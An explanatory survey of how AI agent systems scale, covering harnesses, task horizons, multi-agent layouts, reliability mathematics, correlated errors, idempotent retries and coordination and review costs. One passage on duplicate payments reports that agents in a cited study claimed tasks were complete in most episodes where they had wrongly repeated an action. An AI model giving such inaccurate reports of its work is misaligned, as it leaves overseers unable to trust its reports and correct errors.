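# Scalability of Agentic AI Systems: What Fails When Agents Run Long Tasks, in Large Numbers and Across Organisations

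## What it means to run AI agents at scale

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, using software tools to carry it out and reading the result, until it finishes or something stops it. For example, an agent can open an invoice, look up the order behind it and pay the supplier, whereas a chatbot answers questions about the invoice. Programmers were the first to use agents heavily, and other office workers have followed.

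Agents now succeed often enough that companies want to give them more to do, but it is unclear whether an agent that can handle a small job can also handle a large one. A large job may take weeks instead of minutes, involve dozens of agents, or span more than one company. Errors can build up, agents can spend their effort coordinating with each other, and the people responsible can run out of time to check the results.

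Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks in *The Horizon Gap*. They complain that researchers use the field's basic terms very loosely, and that papers on quite different problems cite each other as a result. One ordinary office task is enough to define most of these terms.

### One batch of invoices, from first action to last

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts office uses an agent instead of a clerk to process 40 supplier invoices at the end of the month. The agent has to compare each invoice with the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy, and with the delivery record, which lists what arrived. It then has to pay the invoices that match and query the others.

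A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to do things like open a folder. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It builds the model's input, runs its tools, keeps state and decides when to stop. In the accounts office, the harness first gives the model the clerk's instructions, a rule that a manager must approve any payment above $10,000, and a list of tools for reading files, searching the company's records, sending email and scheduling payments. The model's first output is a request to list the folder. The harness runs the request and adds the 40 file names to the model's input. Each cycle of choosing an action and reading its result is called a step.

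In the second step, the agent opens the first invoice, which bills for 500 steel brackets at $4.20 each, or $2,100. In the third, it opens the purchase order, which has the same quantity and price. In the fourth, it opens the delivery record, which shows that only 480 brackets arrived. In the fifth, it emails the supplier to ask for a credit of $84, and it does not schedule payment. The second invoice matches on every line, so the agent schedules the payment. Each invoice takes four steps, so the whole batch takes about 160, including the listing at the start and a report at the end.

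*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop with three equations. At step t the agent has a history h(t), which contains the task and every action and result so far. It chooses an action a(t) = π(h(t)), where π stands for how the model chooses. The environment returns an observation, o(t) = E(a(t)). The harness then appends the action and observation to the history, so that h(t+1) = h(t) + (a(t), o(t)). Each choice therefore depends on earlier actions and their results, including any mistakes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history outgrows that limit the harness must cut or summarise it.

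File 31 is a second copy of the invoice in file 17, which the supplier sent again under a new file name. It matches the order and the delivery record, just as file 17 did. The agent processed file 17 more than fifty steps earlier. It can still catch the duplicate if the invoice number remains in its history or if it searches the payments ledger before paying. If the harness has condensed the early steps into a line such as "files 1 to 20 processed" and the agent skips the ledger, the company pays twice.

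Either the model or the harness could have prevented that failure. Chen and colleagues observe that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together. A benchmark score for a model alone is therefore a weak guide to how useful the model will be in an office.

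Suppose the agent does search the ledger. It sets the duplicate aside, works through the last nine files and writes its report: 35 payments scheduled, another of $14,500 waiting for the manager, three queries sent to suppliers, and one duplicate. The model makes no further tool calls, so the harness stops the run.

That leaves the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, actions and results in that run. *Agent observability*, a guide from an industry body called the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), recommends recording every model call and tool call under a single run, so that an engineer can find where things went wrong. Even a complete trace doesn't establish whether the job got done. Anthropic's testing guide separates the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent that books flights may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the tester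 has to check the airline's database for the reservation. Likewise, the accounts office has to check the bank's queue for the 35 payments.

Those payments and the emails to three suppliers are external effects, meaning changes the agent makes outside its own state. If the harness crashes at step 100 and an engineer restores the agent from a copy saved at step 60, the restore removes the last forty steps from the agent's history but does not reverse the payments.

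### Longer tasks, more agents, more places

The company is pleased with the result and wants to use agents more. It can give them longer tasks, add agents, or use them in more departments and with more outside firms. Each of these causes different problems.

Longer tasks have more dependent steps, and the number of these steps is the task's horizon. The invoice batch has a shorter horizon than its roughly 160 steps suggest, because most of them form separate chains of four, and a mistake over the brackets doesn't affect the next supplier's bill. When the same agent closes the month's books, the invoice totals feed the cash forecast and the forecast feeds the decision on how much to borrow, so one wrong match early on can distort everything the agent does later. The research group METR tracks progress on long tasks with a different quantity, the time horizon. This is the length of task that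 an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Tasks that take a long time can cause further problems, even if they involve few steps. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places an order and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent is idle for most of that time, but its process may restart, and messages may arrive late, twice or never. The supplier may also raise the price after the order is placed, so the agent's information about the world can be out of date even when its record of its own actions is perfect.

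Adding agents introduces messages and shared state. A single agent has its whole history in one place, up to the limit on its input. Agents in a team each see only part of the history and, as Kim and colleagues point out, have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of it. They also act on the same records, so if two agents search the ledger at the same moment, one holding file 17 and the other file 31, both will find no earlier payment and both will pay.

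This can happen even to a company that believes it has only one agent. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains how to build agents that run indefinitely, idle until an email or a timer triggers them. If each event calls the agent directly, two that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. The fix, long used in ordinary software, is to put events in a durable list for a worker to process. The list records the status of each event so that the worker can discard repeats. Many failures in systems with many agents are of this kind, and a better language model would not fix them.

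Moving into more domains and organisations exposes agents to unfamiliar conditions and divides responsibility. The agent that did well in the manufacturer's office might next go to a hospital, where half the invoices are paper scans and approval rules differ by ward. Even within a single firm, competence in one kind of work poorly predicts competence in a related kind. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model after training.

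Responsibility becomes divided when the other side also has an agent. Suppose the bracket supplier's agent agrees by email to the $84 credit, and the supplier's finance director later refuses to honour it. The manufacturer, the supplier, the firm that sold the harness and the developer of the model each control part of what happened, and perhaps none of them has a full trace of the exchange. This can end in a dispute even if nobody makes a technical error.

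The three directions are worth separating because solving a problem in one can create a problem in another. Splitting a long task among several agents, for example, shortens each agent's chain of steps but adds messages and shared records.

### One agent or a team

In a single-agent system, one agent runs in a single loop, making every choice and reading every result. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that divide a task or exchange messages about it. Kim and colleagues sort these systems into four layouts according to who communicates with whom. In the independent layout, the agents work separately and a final program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised layout, an agent called the orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and combines their results, and these workers do not contact one another. In the decentralised layout, every agent can message every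 other, and they discuss the task over several rounds until they reach a consensus. The hybrid layout keeps the orchestrator but also lets workers send each other some messages.

If the duplicate invoices in files 17 and 31 go to different agents in the independent layout, neither agent sees both files, and the program at the end compares nothing. Only the ledger can then prevent a double payment. An orchestrator could catch the duplicate if its workers report invoice numbers before they pay, rather than only reporting success afterwards. Agents in the decentralised layout could also catch it if one of them shares the invoice number.

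All this communication adds work. Kim and colleagues measured coordination overhead, the extra computation or messages a team uses compared with one agent on the same task. The overhead was 58% for the independent layout, 263% for the decentralised, 285% for the centralised and 515% for the hybrid, so a hybrid team used about six times as much as a single agent. The newest models in the study were of the generation of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025 and well behind those of December 2026, so the exact percentages may have changed. Whether the extra work improves results depends heavily on the task.

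### How much agents run in late 2026

The heaviest recorded use is inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, measured agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October, and more than two thirds of the researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

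Use of agents is much patchier outside OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, up to June 2026. Among people active on either Codex or ChatGPT over 28 days, 17.3% of those with organisational accounts had used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts. Use also varies widely within OpenAI. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on a June day, while an employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours' worth, which is possible only with several agents working at once. Because outsiders can use the same tool, Johnston and colleagues infer that adoption depends not only on the model but also on access to the relevant files, workers' skills, and whether anyone has set up a way to review the output. That seems right, though OpenAI's staff also have no usage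 limits, which is true at few other employers.

An agent can run for a long time and produce rubbish, so running time does not show whether it does the work well. Evidence on that comes in several kinds, which will not always agree. Reliability theory gives exact answers, but only by assuming things like a fixed chance of error at every step. Experiments simplify working conditions. Kim and colleagues gave each layout the same tools, prompts and computing budget, which isolates the effect of the layout but is unlike most real offices. Field data come from real offices, where it is harder to separate causes. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March, but its researchers had also changed what they delegated, so the rise may reflect better agents, better choices of task, or both. When Anthropic studied its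 customers' agents in early 2026, it could see individual tool calls but could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to. Case reports follow a run from beginning to end, but they cover only the runs that somebody thought worth writing up.

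## Reliability theory: why long chains of steps fail

A rocket made of thousands of good parts can still fail on most launches if the loss of any one part brings it down. Reliability engineering, the study of how and how often systems fail, had a simple rule for such cases well before anyone built an AI agent. The same rule explains why an agent that seldom makes a mistake can still fail at most long tasks. The field also has methods that prevent many of these failures, though several work less well for agents than for rockets.

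### Multiplying the steps

Under Lusser's law, named after the engineer Robert Lusser, the reliability of a system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. The law applies when the system needs every part to work and the parts fail independently. Such a system can be less reliable than its least reliable part. For an agent, the parts are the steps of a task. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and any error ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability p^n.

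An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 steps. Its chance falls below one half at step 69. To succeed 99% of the time over 100 steps, it needs a per-step success rate of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%, which means one error in 10,000 steps instead of one in 100.

How much this matters depends on what counts as failure. At 99% reliability per step, the accounts office's agent has only a 20% chance of completing all 160 steps of the invoice batch without an error. But each invoice is a separate chain of four steps and comes out right 96% of the time, so on average between one and two of the 40 invoices go wrong. Many offices could accept that, but not a 20% success rate at closing the books, where one wrong match can spoil everything after it.

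### Checks, retries and votes

Developers can lower the error rate by waiting for a better model or by combining several unreliable attempts into one reliable step.

Suppose a checker examines every step, catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work. When it catches an error, the agent retries once, again with a 1% chance of error, and the harness accepts the second result whether or not it is correct. A step can end wrong in two ways. Either the agent errs and the checker misses it, with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or the checker catches the error and the retry is also wrong, with probability 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00009. The chance that a step ends wrong is therefore 0.00109, and the chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected errors is 0.99891^100, or about 0.90.

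The checker missed most of the remaining errors, so further retries barely help. Even with unlimited retries, success stays at about 0.90. A checker that caught 99% of errors would raise it to 0.98 with a single retry. If the original checker also rejected 5% of correct steps, some of the needless retries would go wrong and success would drop to about 0.85. The calculation also assumes that each retry is independent of the first attempt, which is optimistic because an agent that misread a blurred invoice may misread it again for the same reason.

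In voting, which needs no checker, three agents attempt each step and the harness takes the majority answer. If each agent has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the vote fails when exactly two agents are wrong, with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297, or when all three are, with probability 0.01³ = 0.000001. The total probability of failure is 0.000298 per step, so the probability of completing 100 steps without a failure is about 0.97. This calculation treats any two wrong answers as a lost vote, although two different wrong answers may only produce a tie.

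Having three agents do the same step and vote on the result triples the work, and their answers have to be comparable. Agents can easily vote on whether an invoice matches its order, but not so easily on three differently worded emails. They must also vote before any of them acts, or the supplier gets paid three times. Where a task meets these conditions, the gains can be very large. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that combined small subtasks, error checks and votes to sustain a task of a million steps.

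### When the copies fail together

The figure of 0.97 depends almost entirely on the assumption that failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together, as when a flood disables both the main pump and the backup in the same basement. Engineers usually account for this with the beta-factor model, which assigns a fraction β of each part's failures to a shared cause that disables every copy at once and treats the rest as independent.

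If β is one tenth, the shared cause accounts for 0.001 of each agent's 0.01 error rate. When the shared cause is absent, each agent errs with probability (0.01 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001), or about 0.00901, and two or more of the three err together with probability 0.00024. The vote therefore fails with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00024, or about 0.00124, and success over 100 steps falls from 0.97 to 0.88. Four fifths of the vote's failures come from the shared cause. Adding voters cannot remove these failures, so even with a thousand agents, success over 100 steps would not exceed 0.999^100, or about 0.90.

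| Method, with a 1% error rate per attempt | Chance that a step ends wrong | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% | 0.37 |
| Checker that catches 90% of errors, one retry | 0.109% | 0.90 |
| Vote of three, independent errors | 0.030% | 0.97 |
| Vote of three, a tenth of errors shared | 0.124% | 0.88 |
| Vote of three, half of errors shared | 0.508% | 0.60 |
| Vote of three, nine tenths of errors shared | 0.900% | 0.40 |

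Copies of one model seem to belong near the bottom of this table. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks and scored them with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, they failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. Independent agents with those failure rates would both fail on 14.6% of tasks, but these two both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time. One agent passed its work to the other in this test, so some errors may have carried over, but the pattern also appeared in layouts where the agents never saw each other's output. Using a different model for one of the two agents weakened the correlation between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company made no reliable further difference.

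These tasks were hard for small models, and part of the overlap probably comes from tasks that almost any small model would fail. Voting still offers little protection on such tasks, because their difficulty is a common cause of failure for all the voters.

Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guesses. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if the two came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger fraction of them.

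In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A formula from survey statistics converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones: k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation). This gives 2.2 for the nine judges, and adding more similar judges could never raise it above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Most of the models dated from 2024 and 2025. People also often disagree about such sentences, so errors may be less correlated on tasks with clear answers. They may be more correlated on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three older models had an average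 correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether mixing model families reduces shared mistakes, and found that the models' accuracy mattered more than their variety. The study used 15 openly available models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). When the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared mistakes barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the verdicts and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

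That conclusion may not carry over to agents that rarely make errors. If two agents each have an error rate of 1%, the independent term in the formula is 0.01%, while a correlation of 0.26 adds 0.26%. Nearly all joint errors would come from the correlation, and the drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove about a quarter of all joint errors. This assumes that correlations stay the same as errors become rare, which nobody seems to have established.

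A pairwise correlation is also a poor guide to how often an entire pool of agents fails together. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a 2026 model of multi-agent systems, gives the example of a ledger transaction that agents get wrong 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between attempts. If the correlation comes from occasional shocks that hit every agent at once, even unlimited voting leaves an error rate of 0.7%. Other patterns with the same correlation can leave up to 3.1%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including some of the strongest of mid-2026, were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice what their pairwise correlations predicted. No vote among those models can therefore be right on more than 94.8% of the set. These figures rest on only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key would look the same as a problem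 that is too hard for every model, so the true ceiling may be higher.

Voting can still reduce failures when errors are correlated. In a well-known experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-launch program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents using various models and programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Yet taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number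 of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures.

Voting therefore helps most when the user cannot tell which agent is bad. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had agents on three models read official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. The weakest model failed in 30 of 90 runs, the vote in one, and the best model alone in none. Every answer also passes through the component that counts the votes, which can itself fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if it failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model.

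### Recovering from an error

Checks and votes try to stop an error from entering. Dependable computing, the engineering of computers that must keep working when parts of them fail, also covers what to do once an error has entered. In this field, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. There is still time to act between an error and the failure it would cause. In the accounts office, the fault might be a summary that drops the invoice numbers of the first 20 files. The error is the agent's resulting belief that file 31 is new, and the failure is the second payment.

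Ordinary software has well-tried ways to use that time. The system saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state, at regular intervals. If something goes wrong, it rolls back to the last good copy and repeats the work from there. Repeating a request is harmless if the request is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once, as with setting a supplier's phone number. Repeating a payment would pay the supplier twice, so payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that the client sends with every attempt at the same payment. The service makes at most one payment per label and answers any repeat with the original result. Wang and colleagues describe three ways agents undermine these methods.

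When an agent retries a request, the model writes the request anew and may change the wording, the amount or the label. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, a 2026 proposal for safer retries, computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. If the agent writes "invoice 1187, brackets" on its first attempt and "brackets, inv. 1187" on its second, the keys differ and the service treats the attempts as two separate payments.

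Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking the ledger before retrying is not always enough to prevent a duplicate payment. Suppose a payment request gets no reply. The network may have lost it, or it may be in a queue and go through in an hour. The ledger shows no payment in either case. An agent that guarantees payment even when a request is lost must eventually send another, and if the first was only delayed, the supplier gets paid twice. Waiting before retrying prevents this only if someone knows the longest possible delay.

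Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated episodes. The strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5% of episodes when they could check the records to see whether it had already taken effect. They repeated it in 56% of episodes when the original request was still on its way, and in 74% of episodes the action took effect twice because the network had delivered the request twice. When every service accepted keys, duplicates across all the models fell from 28% to 4% of episodes. In each remaining case, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or had changed the key on the retry. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, so their reports would not have alerted anyone.

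Weaker protection is common, and it leaves the outcome to luck. In *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failed actions, a simple retry after a lost reply duplicated the effect in all 400 runs on five workflows that had neither keys nor database constraints. In another workflow, the database prevented the duplicate by refusing a second record with the same identifier. It is probably safest for the harness or the service to derive the key from something the model does not write, such as the supplier's invoice number.

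Stored state causes a different problem. A conventional system can verify that a saved file is intact by using a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. An agent's state also includes beliefs, and an intact note can be false. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that changes "not checked" to "verified". Every later copy repeats the mistake, and rolling back to a checkpoint made after the summary restores it. Even an earlier checkpoint does not help if it contains the bad plan that led to the mistake. This is one reason why restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

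Rollback also leaves external effects in place, so an agent restored to a state with no record of its latest payments may schedule them again. Wang and colleagues report that security researchers produced double payments and unauthorised forwarding of email when they tested five systems for restoring agents. Engineers can attempt compensation, an action that offsets the original one, such as a refund. But a refund can fail too, and no action can undo the disclosure once a supplier has read a confidential email. Some newer systems therefore hold outgoing actions in a queue and release them only after a check, so that somebody can still stop an action before it takes effect.

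### Accidents without a broken part

All these methods are ways to find a part that failed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe an accident in which no part obviously failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. All three behaved roughly as they normally do, but the machine still received the wrong maintenance.

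The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve there had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow argued that two properties together make such accidents inevitable in the long run. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that each event quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to stop and think. He called the accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, and warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interactions. For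 example, at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate fitted as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied that some organisations run complex and tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and studied examples in aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply. Such organisations train constantly, give people overlapping duties, encourage staff to report small mistakes, and in an emergency let whoever knows most take charge regardless of rank. Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found enough close calls to side largely with Perrow. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow studied accidents and the Berkeley group studied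 organisations that had avoided them.

Perrow is the more useful guide to design for a company that runs agents. Complexity is hard to remove from a system whose parts communicate in ordinary language, but the company has some choice over how tightly those parts are coupled. If the accounts office holds every payment until the next morning, payments are slower, but someone has until then to notice the duplicate. The habits the Berkeley group admired are harder to copy because they depend on experienced people who watch the work closely and have time to spare.

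### What p^n leaves out

The product in Lusser's law is exact, even if the steps are not independent, as long as each factor is the chance of getting a step right given that all earlier steps went right. The weak point is the simplification to p^n, which assumes that this chance is the same at every step and in every task. Half-life models of agents, which treat failure like radioactive decay, make the same assumption.

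In real tasks, some steps are more likely to fail than others, and knowing which ones makes checking more effective. Suppose that 90 of 100 steps never fail, while the other ten each fail 10% of the time. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance that the whole task succeeds is 0.9^10, or 0.35, almost the same as before. Checking only those ten steps, with a checker that catches 90% of errors as in the earlier example, raises that chance to 0.83. If all 100 steps were equally risky, checking ten of them would raise it only from 0.37 to 0.40.

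Dependence between errors, which makes voting much less reliable, can raise a chain's success rate. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it gets 99.9% of steps right on the easy ones and 98.1% on the hard ones. The average is again 99%. Over 100 steps, the agent succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 53%, well above the 37% that p^n predicts from the average, because the errors cluster in tasks that would have failed anyway. Dependence can also have the opposite effect within a task, if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

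The largest omission in p^n is recovery, because the formula counts a task as lost at the first error. Wang and colleagues replace it with a simple model in which an agent is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean agent has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. An agent that never notices its errors has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps, and about a 5% chance of ending clean. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, both figures rise to about 60%, even though it makes errors at the same rate. These numbers are only illustrative. Recovery also has to come before the irreversible step, so an agent has to discover a duplicate invoice before the payment goes out.

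## Models of coordination cost and supervision cost

Every check, vote and held payment makes more work for another agent or a person. Long before AI agents existed, engineers and managers had formulas for how such work grows. These formulas help explain why a large team can be slower than a small one, and how the people who review a team's work can come to limit its output.

### Work that has to happen in order

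Amdahl (1967) argued that connecting large numbers of processors would speed up computers less than many designers hoped. About 40% of the instructions in production work were housekeeping, such as managing data, and apparently had to run one after another. Even if engineers halved that share, housekeeping would limit a machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

Amdahl's paper had no equations, but engineers now write its argument as a formula called Amdahl's law. If a fraction a of a job must be done in sequence and N workers share the rest equally, they finish N / (1 + a(N − 1)) times as fast as one worker. However large N becomes, the speedup stays below 1/a.

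In the invoice batch, everything except the listing at the start and the report at the end can be divided among agents. Forty agents with one invoice each could finish in the time of six steps, about 27 times as fast as a single agent. Closing the month's books is harder to divide. If half of that work has to wait for earlier results, no number of agents can make it twice as fast. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed coding teams of up to five agents in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, and found that speedups on easily divided work generally stayed below Amdahl's limit.

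Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems. If the divisible part of the work grows with the number of workers, N workers complete a + (1 − a)N times as much work as one. When a is 5%, 50 workers complete nearly 48 times as much. Gustafson's version suits an office that adds agents to handle more invoices, while Amdahl's suits one that wants to close the same books sooner.

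### Channels between workers

Both formulas leave out the effort workers spend talking to each other. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book about managing software projects, divides this effort into training and communication. Training grows in proportion to the number of workers. Communication can grow much faster, because n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four workers form six pairs, 14 form 91, and 50 form 1,225.

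Brooks gives the example of a job that should take three programmers four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, so nine person-months of work remain with two months left. The manager adds two programmers. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of work. Five people then have one month to do the remaining seven person-months, plus the extra work of dividing the job again. Brooks drew from such cases the rule now called Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he admitted that it was an outrageous oversimplification.

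Training should be a smaller problem with agents than with people. A new agent can read a project's documents in minutes, without taking up a month of an experienced colleague's time. But every new agent has to do that reading again, and it won't learn anything the team never wrote down.

The number of communication channels depends on how the agents are connected. If every message goes through an orchestrator, N agents need only N − 1 channels. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, recommend a layout of this kind, but caution that the number of channels is different from the total cost. Measurements by Kim, Gu and colleagues support this caution, since centralised teams used slightly more extra computation than decentralised ones despite having fewer channels.

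### When more workers get less done

Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, put waiting and communication into one formula, the Universal Scalability Law. In the form given by Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, the throughput of N workers, relative to one, is:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here a measures contention, the time workers lose waiting for shared resources, and b measures coherency, the effort of keeping workers' information about the work consistent. The formula reduces to Amdahl's law when b is zero. If b is positive, throughput peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b) and then falls.

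If a is 0.05 and b is 0.005, output peaks at √190, or about 14 workers, who together do 5.5 times as much as one. Fifty workers do only 3.2 times as much as one, which is slightly less than four workers would do.

| Workers | Throughput with waiting only (a = 0.05, b = 0) | Throughput with both costs (a = 0.05, b = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 14 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 4.4 |
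| 50 | 14.5 | 3.2 |

The decline is easier to see in the time a fixed job takes. As a fraction of the time one worker would need, that time is 1/N + a(N − 1)/N + b(N − 1). As the number of workers, N, grows, the first term shrinks and the second levels off at a, but the third keeps rising. At 50 workers, the third term makes up 78% of the total.

These values are illustrative. Engineers normally estimate a and b by fitting the curve to measurements. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, fitted it to test results from WebSphere, a business web server, and got 0.18 for a and 0.0005 for b, which puts the server's peak at about 42 simultaneous users.

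In a team of agents, the coefficient a reflects waiting for anything that only one agent can use at a time, such as a locked ledger, a test machine, or an orchestrator that reads reports one by one. The coefficient b reflects the extra work for other agents when one agent changes something they rely on, such as rereading a revised document, answering questions about it, or reconciling two edits to the same file. Holtman and Gunther list read-only queries among the tasks that involve neither the waiting nor the extra work, and updates to shared database records among those that involve both. Forty agents reading separate invoices should therefore scale much better than forty agents editing one cash forecast.

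Better engineering can reduce both coefficients. *Token Coherence* (2026) borrows a method that processors use to keep their local copies of data consistent. The system marks old copies of a shared document as out of date, and an agent fetches the new version when it needs it, which avoids repeatedly sending the whole document to every agent. In simulations, this cut synchronisation overhead by 84% to 95%. If b in the example fell by 90%, throughput would peak at about 44 workers instead of 14, and the peak would nearly double, to 10.7 times the throughput of one worker.

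The analogy with computers has limits. Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, object that laws like Gunther's describe the shape of a curve without explaining what the units do to produce it. The N(N − 1) term assumes that every unit interacts with all the others, or with a fixed fraction of them. This need not be true of a team with an orchestrator. Groups can also do better than the law allows when a and b are positive. Hamann and Reina give the example of three robots that link together to cross a gap too wide for any one of them. Something similar may happen with agents, because each new one adds its own context window as well as more capacity to work, so a team might finish a task whose records would overflow a single agent's context window.

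A bigger difference is that the law counts completed work and assumes the work is correct. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that agents communicate in ordinary language, which is open to interpretation, so they can fail by misunderstanding one another. An agent that misreads another agent's message may produce the wrong forecast without any delay. Agents can also duplicate one another's thinking. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a separate scaling law for how many members of a team contribute independent evidence.

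### The queue for review

Six agents that each finish a piece of work every half hour produce 12 pieces an hour. If a person has to approve each piece and takes five minutes to do it, those six agents take up all of that person's time, and a seventh would only add to the backlog of unapproved work.

Delays become serious well before that point. Suppose that work arrives at random times and that review times vary randomly around an average of five minutes. Queueing theory then gives the average time from submission to decision as S / (1 − u), where S is the average review time and u is the fraction of the reviewer's capacity in use. At 50% of capacity, a decision takes ten minutes on average. At 80% it takes 25 minutes, and at 90% it takes 50. Increasing the work by less than 6% from there, to 95% of capacity, doubles the average to 100 minutes.

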